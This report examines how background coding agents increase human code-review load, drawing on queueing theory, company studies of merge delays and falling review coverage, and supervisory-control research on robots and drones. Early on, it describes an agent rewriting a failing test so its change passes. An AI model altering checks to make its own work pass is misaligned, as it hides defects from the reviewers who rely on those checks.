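# Human review load when one engineer runs many parallel coding agents

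## Coding agents, pull requests and code review

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a whole programming task by editing files, running commands and checking the results in a loop. A *background agent* is a coding agent that works unsupervised and returns a finished change. Several companies released background agents in 2025. An engineer can start one, turn to something else, and start five more, but a person still has to decide whether each change should go into the product. The *review load* is the human time needed to read and judge the changes that arrive in a given period, and the *review capacity* is the human time available to do so in that period. Every change an agent finishes adds to the load, but agents increase capacity only if engineers use the time they save on typing to review changes.

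### From request to merge

Programming teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store of a project's files and their edit history. Suppose an engineer working on accounting software wants the invoice list sorted by date. Before agents, she would have found the right file, rewritten a few lines and tested the result. With a background agent, she types a prompt, a sentence or two describing the change, and picks the repository.

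The agent then gets its own copy of the code. In Codex, OpenAI's background agent, each task runs in its own isolated cloud environment, where the agent can read and edit files and run commands (OpenAI, *Introducing Codex*, 2025). *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a language model chooses an action, the software around it executes the action and returns the outcome, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

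To sort the invoice list, the agent might search for the code that builds it, add a sorting step, and run the project's automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as its developers expect. If one test fails because it relied on the old order, the agent could rewrite that test, run all the tests again and stop. OpenAI said a task typically takes 1 to 30 minutes. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, a blog note from launch day, put the wait at about eight to ten minutes.

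The agent gives the engineer a *diff*, a list of the lines it removed and added. Codex also attaches terminal logs and test output so that she can trace each step. She can ask for revisions or open a *pull request* (PR), a proposed set of code changes that somebody must approve before it joins the shared code. The automated tests usually run again at this point. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author replies or changes the code, and a satisfied reviewer approves. Somebody then *merges* the pull request, accepting it into the shared code. The coding agent from GitHub, the code-hosting site, opens the pull request itself. A person assigns the agent an issue (a written bug report or feature request), and the agent pushes its edits to a draft pull request as it works, then tags the person for review when it finishes.

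An invoice has both an issue date and a due date, though, and the engineer's request did not say which to use. The tests pass either way because nobody noticed the ambiguity and wrote a test for it. Whether the wrong sort order reaches customers depends on what the diff's reviewer knows about invoices.

### Autocomplete, interactive sessions and background agents

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) sorts AI programming tools by how much they do before a person steps in. The oldest kind, autocomplete, predicts the next few words or lines as the engineer types. She accepts or ignores each suggestion as it appears, so she assembles the finished change piece by piece.

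In an interactive session, an engineer asks the tool for a function or a whole fix, watches it work, and can interrupt to correct it. OpenAI calls this real-time pairing and contrasts it with delegation, where she writes the request and then reviews the resulting diff. In the first version of Codex, she could follow the agent's progress but could not correct it partway through. Li and colleagues describe the engineer's remaining role when delegating as setting goals and permissions and reviewing the final changes.

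Interactive sessions and background agents are less distinct than the product names suggest. An engineer does not have to watch an interactive session, and one who accepts every step without reading it is effectively running a background agent.

Company announcements place the shift roughly between May and September 2025. OpenAI released Codex as a research preview on 16 May and recommended giving well-scoped tasks to several agents at once. GitHub (2025) opened a public preview of its Copilot coding agent three days later and announced its general availability on 25 September (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

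GitHub's Copilot coding agent originally required human action at two points. A person had to allow automated workflows, including tests, to run on the agent's changes, and the developer who requested a pull request could not approve it. GitHub has since loosened both requirements. In March 2026, it let administrators waive the first, saying that waiting for a click slows down finding out whether tests pass (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In September, it let them count an AI reviewer's approval toward the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Both settings are off by default.

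Coding agents spread quickly on GitHub. Li and colleagues found 456,535 pull requests there from five agents up to 22 June 2025. Codex, then little more than five weeks old, accounted for 411,621 of them. Only 7,122, under 2 percent, went to repositories with at least 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Many of the others presumably went to personal projects with no colleague to review them. Milanese and colleagues cite a later count that found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of some 128,000 active repositories by February 2026. Such counts rely on signs like branch names and co-author lines, so they miss any agent whose user removed those signs.

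### What code review was for

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalized the *inspection*, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Inspections found defects but took a lot of time, and by the 2010s most companies had moved to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read a small change in a web tool when it suits them. Large studies at Microsoft and Google recorded what engineers got out of this lighter kind of review before coding agents existed.

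In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers and testers, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classifying 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top motive for 44 percent of the programmers, but only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Another 29 percent asked for tidier or more readable code. Review may prevent more defects than the comments show, because comments don't record bugs that authors fix before review. The chapter on review in Google's book about its engineering practices observes that authors take extra care, and finish tests they would have put off, because they know somebody will read the change.

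The second purpose was to spread knowledge of the code. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees mentioned this without prompting, although only 8 percent of the surveyed programmers ranked it first. At Google, it was closer to the original purpose of review. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) interviewed the early employee who had introduced review there, mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review was also meant to ensure that more than one person knew each part of the system. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a recent review of their own code, only two said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable.

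These purposes depend on each other. Microsoft's reviewers reported that their main difficulty was understanding the change, and in the survey, finding defects was the task that required the most understanding. Ninety-one percent of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, typically deeper. Reading each other's changes therefore makes a team better at finding defects later, and if the team stops, the loss may take a while to appear.

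Review also made someone answerable for each change. Managers at Microsoft wanted to prevent anyone from changing the product in secret. At Google, an engineer who approves a change by marking it "looks good to me" asserts that the code does what its author says it does and that another person can understand it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey of practitioners' expectations, describes review as a way to distribute responsibility within a team, and points out that a tool can do part of the judging but cannot bear responsibility. Some respondents gave legal exposure as a reason to expect that people would keep reviewing AI-written code.

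In the Google data, which cover about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, the median developer wrote about three changes a week, reviewed four, and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. Review capacity roughly kept pace with the number of changes without anyone planning it, because each developer a company hired to write changes could also review them.

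### Who reads the change first

A background agent breaks that link because it produces changes without adding a human to review them. The older studies also took for granted that the author had normally understood a change before a second person looked at it, which doesn't hold when an agent writes the change. When people wrote the changes at Google, at least two of them usually understood each change on the day it merged.

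When an agent writes the code, the first human reader may be the engineer who started the agent. She knows why the change exists, which one senior developer at Microsoft called the most difficult thing to grasp in a review. But she also wrote the request, so she may not notice what it left out. In the invoice example, she asked for a list sorted by date and sees one, so she doesn't think to ask which date, as a colleague from the billing team would. Google's chapter defends outside review because a reviewer can give feedback free of the author's perspective, which even the best engineer cannot do for her own work. Reading her own agents' output is useful, but it is closer to what a careful author does before submission than to what a reviewer does after it.

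According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked the agent for the pull request doesn't count, so another reviewer must approve it. If the project doesn't require approvals or has only one developer, the requester's review is the only one.

A colleague who reviews agent-written code sees it fresh but lacks the background. Reviewers at Microsoft used to fill that gap by talking to the author, which they reported doing in 20 to 40 percent of cases. When the author is a program, the colleague can write a comment and GitHub's agent will respond with new code. He can also ask the engineer, but her answer can be no better than her own reading of the diff. If she passed it on unread, he is the first human to see it and has nobody to consult. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), reviewers also get less help from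 experience with the author. Over the years they learn a coworker's strengths and common mistakes and read his code accordingly, but a language model's competence is uneven and varies by chance.

Agent-written code may also be merged without any human reading it. This can happen without recklessness if an engineer trusts the passing tests and the project counts an AI reviewer's approval, or if a colleague approves the change without reading it. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a developer who glances at an agent's diff and approves it. The diff contains a division by zero, the program fails during enrollment, and a student cannot enroll. The model wrote the faulty expression, the developer approved it, and the release process and the organization that runs the service let it through. The example is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the developer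 who answers for code may no longer be the one who wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three people who may be responsible for an AI-written pull request: the one who prompted the agent, the one who submitted the result, and the maintainer who accepted it. Each can reasonably assume that one of the others read the code.

*Who Pays the Review Cost? (2026)* attributes the problem to a lack of visible evidence that a human understood the change, checked it and will stand behind it, rather than to AI authorship. According to the paper, reviewers can work with a generated pull request that includes such evidence. This seems right for a single pull request, but it moves the work of understanding and checking the change to the engineer who started the agent, whose time is also limited.

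OpenAI told users at launch that it "remains essential" for them to review all agent-generated code by hand. One developer in a study by Li and colleagues submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, nearly as many as the 176 the same person had written without agents in three years. This case is extreme, and the agent-written changes were structurally simpler, but a reviewer working at the Google median of four changes a week would still need 41 weeks to review them all.

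As one engineer's output grows, the three purposes of review may not suffer equally. Tests and AI reviewers may take over part of the search for defects. Knowledge of the code is harder to hand over, because a person acquires it only by paying attention. Approving a change makes a person responsible for it even if they haven't read it, and they may then be unable to explain it when it fails.

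## How much review work parallel agents create

An engineer's review load is the number of changes that arrive multiplied by the time she takes to read each one. If her agents return three pull requests a day and each takes her 20 minutes, her load is an hour a day. The Google engineers who spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing four changes took nearly twice as long, almost 40 minutes for each. Review capacity is the number of reviewers multiplied by the time each can give to reviewing. Load divided by capacity is the *utilization*, the share of the available time that reviewing takes up. If the engineer sets aside two hours a day for review, her three pull requests bring her utilization to 50 percent.

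If agents write changes that are longer or harder to follow than people's, each one takes more time to review, and the review load grows faster than the number of pull requests. Researchers mostly have only that number, because code-hosting sites log every pull request but not how long someone spent reading it.

### Why waiting grows faster than load

A team can absorb a good deal of extra load before anyone notices a delay, and then the delay grows very quickly. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer and changes that arrive at random. If S is the average reading time and U the utilization, the average time T from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

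T = S / (1 − U)

The formula follows from two equations. A new change waits while the reviewer finishes the changes already there, N of them on average, and then takes S minutes to review, so T = N × S + S. By Little's law, a general rule about queues, N equals the arrival rate of changes multiplied by T. The arrival rate multiplied by S is U, so substituting for N gives T = U × T + S, which rearranges to T = S / (1 − U).

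If S is 20 minutes, T is 40 minutes at 50 percent utilization, 100 at 80 percent, 200 at 90 percent and 400 at 95 percent. Going from 45 to 90 percent doubles the load but makes the average change take five and a half times as long. These minutes are reviewing time, so for an engineer who reviews two hours a day, 200 minutes is most of two working days, and more if changes pile up while she is doing something else. At 100 percent and above, there is no stable average. If she can review six changes a day and seven arrive, she is 20 changes behind after 20 working days.

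The formula holds only if changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), and the reviewer takes changes in order without hurrying or skipping any. At the same utilization, waits would be shorter if several reviewers shared a queue. If every change took exactly 20 minutes to review, the wait before review would be half as long. Parallel agents make waits longer, because an engineer who starts five at once may get five changes back at about the same time. If changes always arrived in fives, every value of T above would triple.

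The least realistic assumption seems to be that people keep reading with the same care as the queue grows. A team with a growing queue can find more reviewers, spend less time on each change, let some changes through without a human reading them, or accept fewer changes. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes how the open-source project Pi accepts fewer by automatically closing pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. A company that has told its engineers to produce more pull requests can hardly take that option.

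### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; first published in July, revised in November) analyzes what followed, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

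Developers at the company started using AI tools in different months, some before the mandate. The researchers therefore measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they started, and compared that with the change among colleagues in the same month. The mandate put pressure on everyone, so its effect should cancel out. The comparison assumes that adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues' if they had not adopted the tools (the "parallel trends" assumption). Output was flat in the months before developers started, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

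Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but only part of this increase can be confidently attributed to the tools. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using them and grew further with continued use. Its preferred estimate of the overall effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. This uncertainty matters less for reviewers, because they face every pull request regardless of what caused it.

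Company-wide, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people acting as reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If reading time grew in proportion, each reviewer's load in minutes more than tripled.

The company did not review all of this. Review coverage, the share of pull requests that receive at least one human review, fell from 89 to 68 percent. Automated review, in which an AI reviewer examines the change, went from about 19 to about 84 percent of pull requests and overtook human review within months of the mandate. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. Silent approvals, which are approvals without any comment, stayed at about half of all pull requests, but half of a much larger number. Multiplying these shares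 by the growth in volume gives a rough account of where the extra pull requests went:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | about 100 |

Reviews with a comment grew by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Nearly all of the growth was in silent approvals, which may follow a careful reading or no reading at all, and in changes that no human reviewed, which rose about ninefold.

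Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers have not relieved human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, includes a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. The developers with the longest queues may have been the first to adopt AI review.

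He and colleagues also measured delay by comparing AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge, and 22 percent longer from first edit to merge. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The gap suggests that reviewers take longer over AI-written changes or put them off. The researchers attribute it to writing speeding up while reviewing doesn't, but that explanation seems hasty, because both kinds of pull request wait for the same reviewers in the same month, and a long queue would slow them equally.

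The company's overall delays are better evidence of a queue. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. This rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the figure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. The company regained its speed by letting more and more pull requests skip human reviewers, who did not get any faster. By 2026, reviewers may have been saving their comments for harder changes, in which case comparing 73 hours with 63 exaggerates the slowdown.

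Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects are never reverted.

They also describe the company as close to a best case, with unlimited tool budgets, many new repositories and a strong push from management, and suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound. The evidence on review load is weaker, because the careful comparison between adopters and colleagues covers only output. The fall in coverage is one company's trend, with no comparison group. Part of it also came from a decision late in the period to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and managers with the same volume but a different view of the risk could have decided otherwise.

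### Slower merges at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied far more companies in less detail. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used records from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work. The data covered 300 million events, such as opened pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. The researchers compared the changes at each company after it introduced coding agents with those at companies that introduced them at other times.

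After agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49 percent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Comments per pull request rose by 35 percent according to TecnoAndroid and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, while TechRadar gives both 35 and 49 percent in different places. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the share of employees who took part in reviewing rose by 14 percent.

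If 14 percent more reviewers share 23 percent more pull requests, each has only about 8 percent more to do, yet the delay grew by half. Queueing could explain this, since raising utilization from 80 to 87 percent in the one-reviewer model lengthens T by about half. But the extra requests for changes would also lengthen the delay, because a pull request sent back to its author has to wait for the author too. The averages can't separate these causes, but they do show that very little of the ten days is spent reading.

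These companies seem to have handled the extra volume differently from the company He and colleagues studied. By March 2026, 80 percent of them used some form of AI review, but UA.News reports that AI agents wrote only 23.3 percent of the review comments. They mostly kept people reviewing and accepted slower merges, whereas the company with the mandate kept merges fast but let review coverage fall.

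Firms that sell tools for managing engineering teams report larger effects. For its 2026 benchmark, LinearB analyzed 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organizations. Pull requests from agents waited more than five times as long for review as others, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. In June 2025 Faros, another such firm, compared teams among more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, their pull requests were 154 percent larger, and review time was 91 percent longer, according to Dubach's *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*.

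This evidence is weaker because both firms sell remedies for the problem, and because the teams that use AI most may differ from the others in many ways that the published figures don't adjust for. Some of LinearB's gap may also have causes other than busy reviewers. For example, ETN mentions that an agent's pull request may have no clear owner, so nobody asks colleagues to look at it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author, the AI-written ones waited only about 15 percent longer for their first human review, far less than LinearB's fivefold gap.

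### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the extra code from AI tools ended up in finished software. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub's AI tools. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

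The researchers measured output at several stages. A commit is a saved bundle of edits with a short description, and a release is a packaged version of the software with a version number. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of what the developer produced before:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
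| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Repositories worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

Adding up the columns gives the paper's headline result, that commits rise by about 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* and others instead quote the figures for interactive agents alone, from the same estimates: 741 percent more code and 20 percent more releases.

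The 180 percent rise in commits includes those written by background agents, but the 30 percent rise in releases leaves out any effect they have, because a background agent can't publish a release itself and the researchers could not isolate its contribution. Without background agents, commits rise by roughly 140 percent, against the same 30 percent for releases. That gap is still large, but it doesn't measure how background agents affect releases. Their effect on reviewers is clearer in the table, where they add pull requests equal to 72 percent of a developer's earlier output, and all three tools together multiply pull requests by about two and a half.

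The estimates may also be somewhat high, because people tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. The same method gives a 23 percent increase in commits for Docker, a software packaging tool that doesn't use AI. The release figures come only from the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among them, Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while users of Codex and GitHub's interactive agent showed almost no change.

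Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and design decisions. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two must be used in a fixed ratio, so extra code is useless without extra effort. The higher the value, the more easily plentiful code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Their estimates fit a value of 0.25, which is close to the fixed ratio.

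Suppose that 1 percent more code initially raises the next stage's output by half a percent, and that people put in no more effort than before. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the amount of code raises that output by about 21 percent, while an unlimited amount raises it by only about 26 percent. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and going much further requires either more human effort or code that needs less of it per piece.

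However, the 0.25 figure is not independent evidence that people are the limit, because the researchers obtained it by fitting a model in which human effort is the scarce input. The same procedure would still give a low elasticity if the gains shrank for some other reason.

### Is review the bottleneck?

There is good evidence that pull requests wait longer for people when agents write more of them. Many people in the industry go further and now take it for granted that review explains the gap between code written and software delivered. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites about four times as much code for a tenth more delivered value, and writes that "the gap between those numbers is review work." Chen and Stratton conclude that review becomes the bottleneck. For review to be the bottleneck in the sense that matters to a business, it would also have to be the reason that companies don't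 finish more software.

Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in the number of issues and larger features that companies completed, and longer waits alone don't explain this. If 23 percent more pull requests enter a queue and nearly all are eventually merged, then 23 percent more come out, three and a half days later than they used to. A slower queue would explain the finding only if many pull requests were never merged, or if reviewing took so many hours away from other work that features went unfinished. LinearB's data gives some support to the first possibility. Even the best-performing organizations merged only 79 percent of agents' pull requests within 30 days, against 92 percent of people's, and weaker organizations merged 37 percent. Features may also take more pull requests than before if agents' first attempts need more follow-up.

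An earlier version of the same Harvard study makes review look like a less complete explanation. That version covered 500 companies and, according to Jellyfish's summary, also found no significant increase in features shipped. But Jellyfish wrote at the time that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. If companies were not delivering more even though pull requests sped up, something other than review was holding them back. The possible causes Jellyfish lists include gathering requirements, design decisions, testing and coordination between teams. It also suggests that companies were using AI on low-risk maintenance, or that engineers spent the time they saved on better tests. If a product team plans ten features for a quarter, agents may help it finish them sooner, but it will still ship only ten unless someone plans more.

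The GitHub data also fit several explanations. With interactive agents, lines of code increase by 741 percent but pull requests by only 65 percent, and this gap arises before a colleague has anything to review. Some of it may come from developers checking and discarding their agents' output, which is review in a broad sense, and some may come from agents writing more lines for the same job. Releases increase by only 20 percent, and here a backlog of pull requests awaiting review could be responsible. But release schedules could also explain the difference, because a project that publishes a new version every month will have the same release count even if each version contains twice as much.

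Automated testing may also be a bottleneck. CircleCI, which runs tests for software teams, analyzed 28 million test runs and similar automated jobs. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that this activity rose 59 percent, while the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7 percent. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Code that fails its tests doesn't reach the main branch, even when reviewers are available. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 practitioners, also reported by IT Brew, 85 percent agreed that AI had shifted the bottleneck "from writing code to reviewing and validating it." The question combines reviewing and validating, which a company would have to speed up in different ways, and the same GitLab report lists compliance, security scanning and deployment as other places where work stalls.

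Demand may also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. They found more new applications since mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new applications during their first three months. The added applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and faster review would not help with either problem.

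The most direct test would be to reduce human review and see whether a company finishes more work. The company with the 2x mandate came close to doing this. By April 2026, about a third of its pull requests skipped human review, and the company merged the extra pull requests instead of letting them pile up, so human review had probably been limiting how many changes it could merge at that speed. Judging by pull request titles, the number of pull requests for new features per developer roughly doubled. But He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they could not tell how much of this work reached customers.

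## How many unmanned vehicles one operator can supervise

Robotics researchers studied how many machines one person can direct at once long before coding agents existed. In the 2000s, most robots and unmanned aircraft needed several people each, and engineers wanted to reverse that ratio. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can keep working effectively at once the *fan-out*. Their experiments also recorded how people divide their attention when several machines need it, which a queueing formula leaves out.

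### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes how a robot's effectiveness falls the longer it goes without a person's attention. A robot on its way to a target does well at first, then drifts off course or meets an obstacle. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long it can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person must attend to it to restore that level.

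Suppose a robot works alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. It takes up two of every ten minutes, so one operator could look after five such robots. In general,

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver's fan-out is about one.

According to the formula, fan-out rises if robots can work alone for longer or if each interaction takes less time, but improving one can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so much effort that the operator would gain nothing. Neglect time alone can also be a misleading measure, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle and so has a higher neglect time, even though it gets no more done.

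In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The operator looks over the robots and picks one (monitoring and selection), works out what that robot was doing and what has gone wrong (context switching), decides what it should do next (problem solving), and enters the instruction (command expression). The first two parts probably take longer the more robots there are, so each added robot slightly increases the time needed to look after each of the others. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that context switching limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

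Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next, but it may choose badly. If it looks for robots that have stopped making progress, it will keep showing her one with a broken wheel, even though it may be best to abandon that robot. An operator who didn't choose the robot herself may also take longer to understand why it needs attention.

### The maze experiments

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing how long it kept making progress. This overestimated how long people left robots alone. Operators anticipated dead ends and redirected robots early, and they set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

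The researchers therefore switched to *activity time* (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot can be active while its operator watches it. If O is the share of interaction time during which the robot keeps working, then

AT = O × IT + NT

A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so O is 1. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0. The 2004 version of the fan-out equation is

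FO = AT / IT

This version gives the same answer as the 2003 version when robots keep working during interactions. If they stop, it gives one fewer robot because it leaves out the one the operator is instructing. In the example with times of eight and two minutes, the operator supervises five robots, but only four are moving at any moment.

To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had people guide robots through simulated mazes to touch every target as quickly as possible. Each area stayed hidden until a robot reached it. The operator steered a robot by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. The "simple" robot headed straight for its marker and stopped at the first obstacle, while the "bounce" robot could deflect off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. The "plan" robot detected nearby obstacles and calculated a path around them.

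Some students in early trials collected their fee without trying very hard, so the researchers held races among eight people at a time, with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, which was more than they were likely to keep busy, and the researchers took the average number of moving robots as the fan-out. They ran the races with obstacles covering 35 percent of the maze, then again with 22 percent:

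| Robot | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The last column is a proxy for interaction time, which nobody could observe because most of it takes place in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divided activity time by fan-out and called the result *interaction effort* because they couldn't claim it was an exact time. All three robots had the same controls, so the equation implies that interaction effort should be the same for each. It stayed near 3, with no statistically significant difference between robots in either set of races.

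Given how the two quantities were measured, interaction effort equals the average time between commands. If an operator gives a command every three seconds and each command keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds, on average five robots are moving. The races therefore show that people gave commands at roughly the same pace whichever robot they had, and that better robots accomplished more with each command. The races can't show how much of the three seconds between commands went to each of the four parts of interaction time.

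In other tests, interaction effort did not stay constant. On a smaller display that forced operators to scroll, it rose by 46 percent for the simple robot but only by about 25 percent for the other two. A worse interface should raise effort by the same proportion for all three. The simple robot's fan-out in this test was 1.12, so its operators were occupied almost entirely with one robot. The researchers saw them issue command after command with very little planning.

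Another test varied the robots' speed. With the fastest simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time, and effort rose from about 3.1 to 3.67. For the bounce robots, a fivefold increase in speed reduced fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62 and effort from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to operators having fewer robots to monitor and switch between. If so, interaction time measured with a few robots is too low for a larger team, and the equation would overestimate fan-out.

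The simulated robots also never crashed or broke down. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and leave them alone for shorter periods. The task itself can also limit fan-out, an effect they call *task saturation*. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they crowded each other and operators couldn't use many of them, so the researchers spread them around the edge.

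### When vehicles wait

Both versions of the equation assume that the operator attends to a robot as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this makes them too optimistic for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), where a delay can cause a mission to fail. *Wait time* (WT) is how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it, and the paper identifies three sources:

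- **Interaction:** the vehicle waits while the operator works out its problem and enters a solution.
- **Queues:** the vehicle waits while the operator is busy with another one.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** the vehicle waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs her. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next.

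Interaction time already includes the first kind, so Cummings and Mitchell added only queues and unnoticed problems to the equation:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

For a vehicle with eight minutes of neglect time and two of interaction time, an average wait of two minutes lowers the estimate from five vehicles to three.

The correction counts waiting as time the operator is busy. This is cautious because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem may have time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can handle. Wait time also depends on how many vehicles the operator already has, so a figure measured with four aircraft may not hold for eight.

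In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy targets within set time windows. Nine had piloting experience, but none had operated real unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

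The researchers tested four displays with increasing levels of automation, and three people used each one. The "manual" display listed the schedule in a table, and the "passive" one drew it as a timeline. The "active" one also highlighted upcoming periods of heavy work and recommended changes. With the "superactive" display, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Letting automation act unless a person objects is called *management by exception*.

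Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for waits caused by interaction and 35 for those caused by queues. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the calmer session and 72 percent in the busier one. For example, operators forgot to arm and fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

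Including the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator lowered the estimated number of vehicles one operator could supervise in the busier session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The drop was 36 percent even with management by exception, which should have removed most of the queueing. In that mode the computer fired the weapons, but the operators still had to notice when a plan no longer worked.

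The active display did worse than expected. The computer's recommendations were intended to reduce workload, but people became absorbed in them and kept adjusting the schedule to avoid upcoming busy periods while aircraft that needed their attention waited. By the corrected equation, they could not effectively control their four aircraft.

Only three people used each display, so one unusually good or bad operator could account for much of the difference between displays. The display had no statistically significant overall effect on unnoticed waits, but the number of unexpected events had a clear effect. The evidence that people overlook vehicles is therefore stronger than the evidence about which display prevents it. The software also counted a wait as unnoticed whenever an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so it would have included waits in which the operator had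 seen the problem and was thinking about it.

### The 70 percent rule

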